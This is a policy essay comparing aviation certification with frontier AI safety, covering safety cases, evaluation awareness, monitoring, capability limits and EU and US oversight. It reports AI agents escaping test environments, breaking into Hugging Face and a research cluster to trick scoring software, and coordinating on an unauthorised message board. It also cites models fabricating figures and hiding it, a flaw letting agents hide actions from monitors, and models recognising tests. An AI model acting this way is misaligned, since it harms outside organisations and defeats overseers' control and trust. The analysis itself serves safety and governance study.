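Robinson offers a more modest scenario, in which autonomous agents act like ransomware gangs that never sleep and lock hospitals out of their computer systems. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks by human gangs on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. A single airliner crash can kill several times as many. But human gangs have limited staff, and agents that attacked many hospitals at once could plausibly cause as many deaths as a crash.

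The incidents so far support part of this scenario. OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability. In September it published six reports of other misbehaviour. One model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so it could cite the file, and another left itself instructions to invent missing financial figures and hide this from the user. OpenAI warned that the cases did not show how often such behaviour occurs. Nobody appears to have died in any of these incidents, so the step from intrusion to mass harm is still an inference.

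Several prominent people are less worried. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) lists Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who favour continued rapid development. Huang called the concerns of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "distraction", but he also said that if the experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". That is close to premise 2. He seems to disagree about whether the danger is real and who should act on it.

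Premise 3 is true only of some roles. A model that suggests email titles cannot cause as much harm as an air crash, if that is all it can do. The argument therefore supports strict requirements for agents with access to networks or laboratories, and light ones for many common uses of AI.

### What advocates take from aviation

People who want AI companies to learn from aviation do not all want the same thing. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson wants the layers of redundancy and slow planning found in nuclear power plants and busy airports, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. His main complaint is about culture, and he doubts that new laws would be enough.

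Will Hunt at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early comparison in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020). Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes it as a case study of how an industry can adopt AI safety standards in a measured way. Hunt looked for a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut corners on safety to get ahead, and found none in aviation. However, aviation companies already had a strict regulator, so his finding is weak evidence of what AI companies will do without one.

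In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues apply something like premise 2 to the decision to build a system at all. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods might recognise a safety test and behave well until it ends, so passing would prove little. They conclude that governments should not allow developers to build such agents.

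Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues are more hopeful about the evidence. Their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system stays within them. The verifier would produce a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that others could check. In its outlines of possible safety arguments, Anthropic calls a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible". One reason for doubt is that a proof about AI in society, like the proofs about taxiing aircraft, would cover only what its model of the world includes.

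In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits on AI capability that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word fragment is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely ones. A week later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed limits on how far AI may surpass people, even for a perfectly aligned system, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

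EASA limits a model's role rather than its capability. A capability limit makes sense if nobody can keep a very capable model within its role, but perplexity is a rough way to set one. Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

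### Safety cases and their critics

The most developed proposal for supplying the evidence is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, argues that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and offers safety cases as one way to do so. Safety cases allow for new kinds of evidence, so they suit a technology with no established list of objectives. DO-178C, by contrast, fixes the objectives and leaves the safety argument implicit.

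A current project shows how the parts of such an argument depend on each other. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources, to complement its own safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six there for four months. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team will examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
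- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about detection supports the two before it. If monitors catch a fraction d of attempts and detect none in n tasks, the rule of three puts the true rate of attempts below about 3/(dn), assuming attempts are independent. After a million tasks with no detections, that limit is about 3 per million if monitors catch 90% of attempts, but 300 per million if they catch 1%.

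METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

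Some of the sharpest criticism of AI safety cases comes from people who work on safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find "significant limitations" in the cases that AI alignment researchers have proposed, and want those researchers to learn more from established safety assurance. They still want frontier safety cases, but object to how AI researchers use the method. Much of the published work so far consists of outlines. Anthropic says its own are sketches of an argument's structure, and that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

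A long document can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the hazard. He also found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case largely as paperwork to confirm this. An AI company that has already decided to release a model would be tempted to treat its safety case the same way.

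Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that developers work out together how to "red-team" safety cases, or attack them to find weaknesses. This would help prevent false comfort if the attackers had nothing to gain from the release. It would not answer critics who think no safety case for a general model can be good enough. If they are right, premise 4 fails, at least for the most dangerous roles. Premises 1 to 3 would still stand, and premise 2 would require withholding those roles indefinitely.

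### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, comes closer to the aviation rule than most company documents. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks for rewards and can learn to get them by cheating.

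OpenAI wants developers to check training tasks for opportunities to cheat and adjust grading to penalise cheating. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds for blocking the run. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

Other safeguards are meant for cases where alignment fails. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes stronger isolation, tested by having models attack the barriers to find gaps, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A live monitor would alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before it caused harm. The guidelines also call for recording dissent, getting approval from senior leaders, and investigating and disclosing incidents.

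An assurance level also links approval to evidence, but differs from these guidelines in several ways.

| | Development assurance level | OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A function or item on an aircraft | A frontier reinforcement learning run |
| When it applies | Before the design enters service | Before a run continues |
| What determines the rigour | The worst failure condition | General guidelines for frontier runs, with stronger responses to more serious incidents |
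| Form | Fixed objectives, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A | Practices that OpenAI expects to revise |
| Who accepts the evidence | The aviation authority | OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist |

The last difference matters most, because the people who approve the run work for the company that wants it. OpenAI does not claim to match aviation; it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes aviation's rigour hard to reach. This is honest, but premise 2 concerns what should happen in the meantime. A developer that falls short of the goal and continues the run has lowered the standard, even if its practices are better than before.

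The blogger thezvi calls the document a good aspirational list but does not think completing all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about listing risks one by one, because this offers no protection against a risk nobody listed. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Aviation investigators treat near misses similarly, because the safeguard may fail next time.

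The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) partly fills this gap. It says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. In research, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet fully trust a model's alignment. As access widens, the argument for safety has to rely more on alignment. Tying evidence to access is closer to aviation's practice of grading roles.

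### Practices that could carry over

AI companies could adopt several of aviation's practices without a full system of certificates, authorities and assurance levels. The most basic is to put the burden of proof on the applicant, who must show that a system is safe before using it. OpenAI applies this on a small scale in its monitoring. When an alert suggests a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the same principle, an inconclusive test would count against releasing a system.

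Companies could also rate each role by the harm a model could do in it, and require more evidence for higher ratings. The same model might need little evidence to summarise public documents, more to edit a company's code, and far more to run unattended with a hospital's passwords. The rating has to be based on the worst credible outcome, and someone with no stake in a low rating should check it, as Boeing's rating of MCAS showed.

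Aircraft come with stated limits of use, and AI developers could state similar limits for their models. OpenAI has concluded that frontier training should happen without live internet access, a clear limit that an outsider could check. Telling the model to be careful online would be a much weaker limit, because it would depend on the model following the instruction. For a released model, the limits might cover which tools it may use, how long it may work without review, and which decisions it may not make alone.

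A change to a certified aircraft can require new approval, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows why AI developers might want the same practice. It was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised, so evidence about the older model would have given false assurance about the newer one. New tools or a weaker monitor can also invalidate earlier evidence, even if the model's weights stay the same. Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, so developers would need to decide in advance which changes require new tests, just as aviation separates major changes from minor ones.

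Finally, limits can change with experience. EASA calls its criticality limit initial, and OpenAI says its proposed limits on capability could evolve as confidence in safety techniques grows. For this to work, developers need to say what evidence would change a limit. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) points out that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Without those details, a developer could relax the limit whenever it became inconvenient.

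Experience also has to reach the people who set the limits. Airline staff can report mistakes anonymously and without punishment, and analysts combine the reports to look for warning signs before an accident. OpenAI's new disclosures are a step in this direction, since they can include incidents that caused no harm. But ynet also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, claiming they had shared sensitive information with outside security bodies. Aviation's protections cover reports made through approved channels, so an airline might also object to such sharing. AI workers would need an equivalent channel outside their own company to report as freely as pilots do.

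## How a frontier model differs from an aircraft component

Premise 4 is that developers can produce usable evidence for some frontier systems or some roles. One way to test it is to try to assign a frontier model an assurance level, as an aviation assessor would.

### Trying to assign an assurance level

Nobody can list all the functions of a general-purpose model that can search the web, run code and send email, because users keep finding new things for it to do.

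The assessor could rate the model by the worst thing it could do in any use. A model that can break into a hospital's computers could cause many deaths, so its worst failure condition is catastrophic and it needs level A. EASA excludes learned components from that level because there is no means of compliance for some of the level's objectives. The rating would also cover every use of the model, so a company would need level A evidence even to let the model suggest email subject lines.

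The assessor could instead rate each deployment separately. The table gives invented ratings for four uses of the same model. They extend aviation's scale to cover harm on the ground.

| Approved use | Failure the assessor would list | Rating | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting titles for emails | A poor title | No safety effect | E |
| Sorting messages to a clinic, with a nurse reading each one | An urgent message low in the queue | Major | C |
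| Changing hospital drug orders with nobody checking | Wrong doses for many patients | Catastrophic | A |
| Solving hacking exercises on isolated computers, as a test | A wrong answer | No safety effect | E |

The first three ratings seem sensible, but the last is badly wrong. OpenAI's agents were doing roughly this job when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the harm did not depend on whether they solved the exercises.

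A hazard assessment also covers unintended functions, which for an AI agent include breaking into someone else's computers. On an aircraft, though, the wiring limits what an unintended function can do. A traffic detector connected only to a display can do nothing worse than show the wrong picture, so the assessor rates the hazard from the worst picture it could show. If an agent might get out of its test environment, its unintended functions include everything it could do outside, and the rating goes back up to level A.

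A model rated by its deployment therefore gets a lower level only if it cannot act outside its assigned role. That depends on the model's skill and the strength of the barriers around it, which a job description doesn't cover. Aircraft certification rarely faces this problem because aircraft components meet several conditions that frontier models meet only partly or not at all.

### A stated function

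Engineers test aircraft software against detailed requirements, but a general model has only very broad ones, such as being honest and refusing to help with crimes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests against such requirements. Anthropic wrote about 2,100 scenarios and ran about 4,100 sessions in which another AI model probed the model being tested. A judge model scored each session on several dozen behaviours, such as helping with fraud and flattering the user.

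Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret because they depend on which scenarios it chose, and that they are mainly useful for comparing models. A certification authority needs an absolute answer, because a new detector can be better than the old one and still not be good enough.

The best reply is to deploy the model narrowly. A company that gives a model one job can write requirements for that job and measure how often the model fails. There is good evidence that narrowing helps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which it could attack outside software projects. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra attacked them in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they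 ruled it out more explicitly.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in such exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT.

These results support premise 4 for ordinary uses, but two failures in 500 runs are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 1.3%, at 95% confidence.

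### A bounded operational domain

An aircraft component has a stated operational design domain, but a language model can receive any text and whatever its tools return. Developers can still identify some conditions that matter, such as the language, the length of the task and the presence of other agents. Anthropic lists all three among seven blind spots in its audit and says "full coverage is impossible".

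Missing one operating condition can matter a great deal. The test that led to the July break-in had 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Whether a task was possible turned out to be one of the most important of the agents' operating conditions. Anthropic's list of blind spots, published in September, includes impossible tasks.

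Developers can make the domain smaller. A model that answers questions about an airline's baggage rules, in English, with no tools and a limit of ten messages, has a domain that an engineer could sample reasonably well. Conventional software can enforce the message limit and withhold the tools regardless of what the model outputs, so these limits are more dependable than instructions to the model.

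People pay for agents largely because agents can handle situations nobody planned for, so narrowing the domain an agent may operate in weakens the reason to use a frontier model. Some operating conditions are also hard to enforce. Software can easily count messages, but checking whether a difficult task is possible may be as hard as solving it.

### Failure conditions that can be listed

A frontier model's possible failures are harder to list in advance than a conventional system's. OpenAI recently expanded the categories of misaligned behaviour it tracks from 6 to 11. Some of the July agents had the correct answers but kept attacking Hugging Face for days, on the mistaken assumption that the scoring software would also check how they had found them. An engineer is very unlikely to have listed that hazard beforehand.

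The list may not need to include causes, though, since aviation assessors grade effects. A developer could list the effects to prevent, such as leaking private data, damaging systems outside the task or helping someone make a weapon, without predicting how each might happen.

OpenAI already grades behaviour by severity, from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that seem part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and simulated what Astra would have done next. Its monitor flagged 34 cases at level 3 or above, about one task in 1,600, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged none at level 4.

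With no level 4 flags in 54,218 tasks, the rule of three puts the true rate below about one in 18,000, if the monitor misses nothing and the tasks are typical. To show a rate below one in ten million, aviation's hourly target for hazardous failures, OpenAI would need 30 million tasks without a level 4 flag. Developers can therefore list effects and produce useful figures for moderate harms. For the worst harms, they face the same testing problem that Butler and Finelli described for conventional software in 1993.

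### A component frozen after approval

Frontier models come closest to meeting this condition. A released version normally keeps the same weights, so in the FAA's terms it is a learned system rather than a learning one. Anthropic runs most of the tests in its system card on the final version of the model.

But behaviour also depends on what surrounds the weights. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix on dots, a new product made up of always-on agents that run on Astra. In aviation, this new role would call for a new hazard assessment even if the weights had not changed. With Claude Fable 5.1, an older model may take over the conversation when safeguards block a request. Anthropic found that this made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, so an approval of Fable 5.1 would have to cover the older models too.

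Memory can also change what a frozen model does. An agent that reads notes left by earlier agents may act on information it was not given during testing. The July agents shared discoveries this way, so an agent that started late could use far more knowledge than one that started early, without further training. A system of such agents can behave like the learning systems that the FAA will not yet approve.

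Developers can solve most of this with ordinary engineering. They can keep the model version, instructions, tools and backup models fixed, erase the memory between tasks, and repeat the relevant tests when any of these change. The main drawback is slower updates. The tests must also measure each kind of failure separately, because one kind can get worse even when the average does not. Astra, for example, had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated coding tasks, but more flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

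### Failures that do not depend on being tested

Test results are useful only if the system behaves the same way in service under the same conditions. Conventional software can be programmed to behave differently, as in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which reduced their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. The trace links in DO-178C help prevent this in aircraft, because code that detects a test would have no legitimate requirement behind it. Nobody can search a language model for such code, and the model may be able to recognise a test even if nobody intended it to.

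Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a language model's internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, and concluded that models may easily recognise current deception tests as artificial.

In a larger study, *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the output would go to a user or to an evaluator. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen test record would get a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than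 that company's older ones.

These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The records of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble a company's actual traffic. On the other hand, the tested models are older than Astra, and the trend suggests newer ones recognise tests more easily.

Developers often estimate awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives reasons to distrust such counts. In all six open models studied, a simple detector applied to the model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted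 which responses did. Part of that signal may come from differences in style between test questions and ordinary chats, so it does not prove the models silently recognised every test.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". Later that month, it reported significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

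The effect on safety evidence is clearest in Apollo Research's three-day examination of Astra, which OpenAI describes. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, because Astra was so often aware of being tested and the examination was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Heidari and colleagues cite another case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

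A simple calculation shows how much could depend on awareness. Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate r when it takes a situation to be real, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the measured rate m is

m = (1 − a)r, so r = m / (1 − a)

Astra's measured rate in the research task was 0.17%. Its real rate would be 0.34% if it recognised half of the tests, and 17% if it silently recognised 99% of them. The measured rate is the same in both cases, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the share it recognised.

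The formula assumes that recognising a test improves behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. But awareness can also make behaviour worse. In some sessions Anthropic examined, an early version of Mythos 5.1 internally treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. AISI could not tell how far Astra's attacks in the hacking exercises depended on recognising that the exercises were simulated. A test may therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. An authority cannot set a safety margin for this error because it knows neither the direction nor the size.

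OpenAI's simulated coding tasks are the best reply so far, because they start from real work. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the whole improvement, though awareness that the models didn't mention could still explain some of it.

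The method works well for behaviour that comes up in daily work. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because few real tasks give a model the chance to cause one. Testers have to invent those situations, which the model can more easily recognise as tests.

### No serious hazard before installation

A neural network can't crash an aircraft while it is still being developed on the ground. Flight tests involve some danger, but mostly to a small crew that has accepted it. Aviation authorities can therefore concentrate on the moment a design enters service.

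The model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal research model that OpenAI was never going to put into service. OpenAI was testing it and several others on ExploitGym, a very difficult set of hacking exercises. OpenAI wanted to learn what the models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its released products have. Many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

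Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained limited private data and accessed its internal messaging platform. Some agents copied private test data to a public page. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, reports in a published summary that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026). The internal research model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The most common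 reason agents gave in their reasoning was to find out how the scoring software worked so they could trick it. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the intrusion on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. One team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was.

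A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this model. The July incident, in which the testing itself caused the harm, also shows a conflict that aviation rarely faces. Developers need to test a model's dangerous abilities to know what safeguards it needs, but they may have to remove some of the safeguards to see those abilities in full.

The best reply is to treat training and testing as roles that need their own assurance. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running on these tests. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or reinforcement learning run. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI reports that in a new test based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond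 its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

These measures would probably have prevented or limited the July break-in, but most of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI, because METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover the safeguards or the planned fixes. A test designed after an accident is also better at showing that a developer has fixed the cause than at predicting the next accident.

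Large groups of agents make the remaining risk harder to judge, because one agent could start a break-in that others join. A software fault may exist throughout an aircraft fleet, but a failure in one aircraft does not spread to the others. Suppose that 1,200 agents are running and each has a 1% chance of starting such a break-in. At least one will almost certainly do so. If better safeguards cut each agent's chance to 0.01%, there is still an 11% chance that at least one does, so a hundredfold reduction in each agent's risk reduces the group's risk only about ninefold.

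### Limiting roles and limiting capability

EASA can limit the role of a runway-recognition network without limiting its capability, because even a better version outputs only a position and can cause harm only through its role.

The monitor on the low-flying cargo drone could likewise be designed without considering the network's capability, because the drone's physical limits determined the worst possible dive. A software agent has no such fixed limit, and the worst it can do before a monitor stops it depends partly on how good it is at finding weaknesses. A barrier that contained one model may therefore not contain a more capable successor.

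Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The software that keeps a model in its role is also a protected system, so developers can no longer assume that it will contain the model and have to show that it does for this particular one. Disconnecting the model from everything else is safer but rules out most of the work people want agents to do.

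A frontier model's capabilities can also cause harm when someone uses it outside its intended role, whereas the runway network can only find runways. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public with safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can get Mythos 5.1 with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

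Limiting a model's role is not enough to prevent harms like these, so developers have added thresholds for dangerous capabilities that apply however the model is used. Laboratories similarly choose the level of containment for a dangerous virus largely by what it could do if it escaped. The thresholds do not cap capability. OpenAI released Astra after it reached the Critical level, but with stronger safeguards and without giving ordinary users its full cyber abilities.

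A claim that a model falls below a capability threshold also needs evidence. Testers must try hard enough to bring out the ability, and the model must not underperform on purpose. Anthropic reviewed 800 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities and found no sign of deliberate underperformance that would have affected the results. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, from very low to low, because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

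It is often easier to show that a weak model can't do something than that a strong model won't. If a model fails simple security exercises even when experts help it, a well-built test environment will probably contain it. Its developers can then freeze the version, narrow the domain and measure the errors, much as they would for an aircraft component at level C or D. Premise 4 is true for models like this, and for stronger models in roles where people can check the output and undo mistakes, provided the barriers hold.

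Developers of the most capable agents with access to code and networks can show that one model behaves better than another, and that some moderate failures are uncommon. They cannot yet show that catastrophic failures are as rare as aviation would require. An approval for such an agent would have to state its role and the level of capability that testers had shown the barriers could withstand. A more capable model would then need new evidence even if it did the same job.

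## Who can refuse approval, and what refusal costs

An airline may not carry paying passengers in an aircraft whose design has no type certificate, so an aviation authority can keep a neural network out of service by not approving it. Premise 5, that someone can enforce a refusal, is therefore true in aviation. No authority has the same power over frontier AI. The European Commission can act against a model after its release, the American federal government relies mostly on companies' promises, and the companies have made the most important refusals so far.

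### Why refusals hold in aviation

A manufacturer earns little from a design until an authority approves it, so delay gives the manufacturer a strong reason to produce the missing evidence. Authorities also control testing. A prototype needs an experimental certificate in the United States or a permit to fly in Europe, and either can limit where the prototype flies and who is aboard.

A manufacturer gains little by moving to a more lenient country, because it still needs foreign regulators' approval to sell to airlines abroad. China certified the Comac C919 airliner in 2022, but European airlines cannot register one until EASA also approves the design. In 2025 EASA's director said approval would take another three to six years.

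A second authority can also correct the first. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, waited until 13 March. EASA also did its own review of the redesigned aircraft and cleared it two months after the FAA did. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed to harmonise their approval pathways for advanced technologies, according to AVweb (2026). Harmonisation would leave manufacturers fewer differences to exploit, but a second review is a safeguard only if each authority remains willing to disagree with the other.

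Refusing a learned component also disrupts little. If EASA turns down a neural network that guides landings, the airline lands the same aircraft with conventional equipment, and its passengers are about as safe as before. Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was harder because airlines already depended on it. The grounding disrupted their schedules and cost Boeing billions of dollars. An authority is under much less pressure when it refuses something nobody uses yet.

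### The European Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act also lets it require a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which is the closest equivalent to grounding an aircraft.

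But a provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. It must notify the Commission when training passes a set amount of computing, or when it knows it will, so officials may hear about a large run before it ends. The Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only for research, such as the one mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

To remove a released model, the Commission would first have to collect information and establish grounds to act. By then, businesses may have built products on the model and would be harmed by its withdrawal, as airlines were by the MAX grounding. Fines are easier to impose but weaker. A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, and a company might accept that to release a model early.

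So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. Its AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said such requests always come first but investigations are possible. She also said officials had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. An authority in that position would struggle to stop a dangerous model quickly.

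In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several advocacy groups urge the Commission to go further and use the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Virkkunen's account supports them on this point. No one appears to have announced a withdrawal order by early December.

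The EU can ban a use of AI when legislators agree that it is harmful. Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or use AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and companies that do so risk fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban restricts a role, as EASA's limit does, but legislators imposed it because they knew the use did harm, whereas EASA excludes networks from critical roles because nobody can yet show that they are safe there.

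The Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to certification, because providers must assess a system before they sell it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, after the postponement, these rules will apply first to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and later to safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. Many providers in the first group may assess their own systems. The rules apply to systems with a stated use, so they will not give the Commission a certificate to withhold from a general model.

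### Audits and promises in the United States

California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit can show that a company's safeguards do not work, or that the company ignored its own rules. However, an audit requirement doesn't by itself let anyone forbid a training run or release. The law would also have to make the training run or release depend on the auditor's finding.

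California already acts after the fact. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to change its conduct, but the company keeps operating while the state argues its case. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws might apply to them. Liability can discourage carelessness in advance, but only if companies expect to lose in court.

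The federal government's main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump signed with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to follow up on the findings. Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the agreement has no legal force, penalties, supervising agency or certification process, and doesn't specify what the auditors must test.

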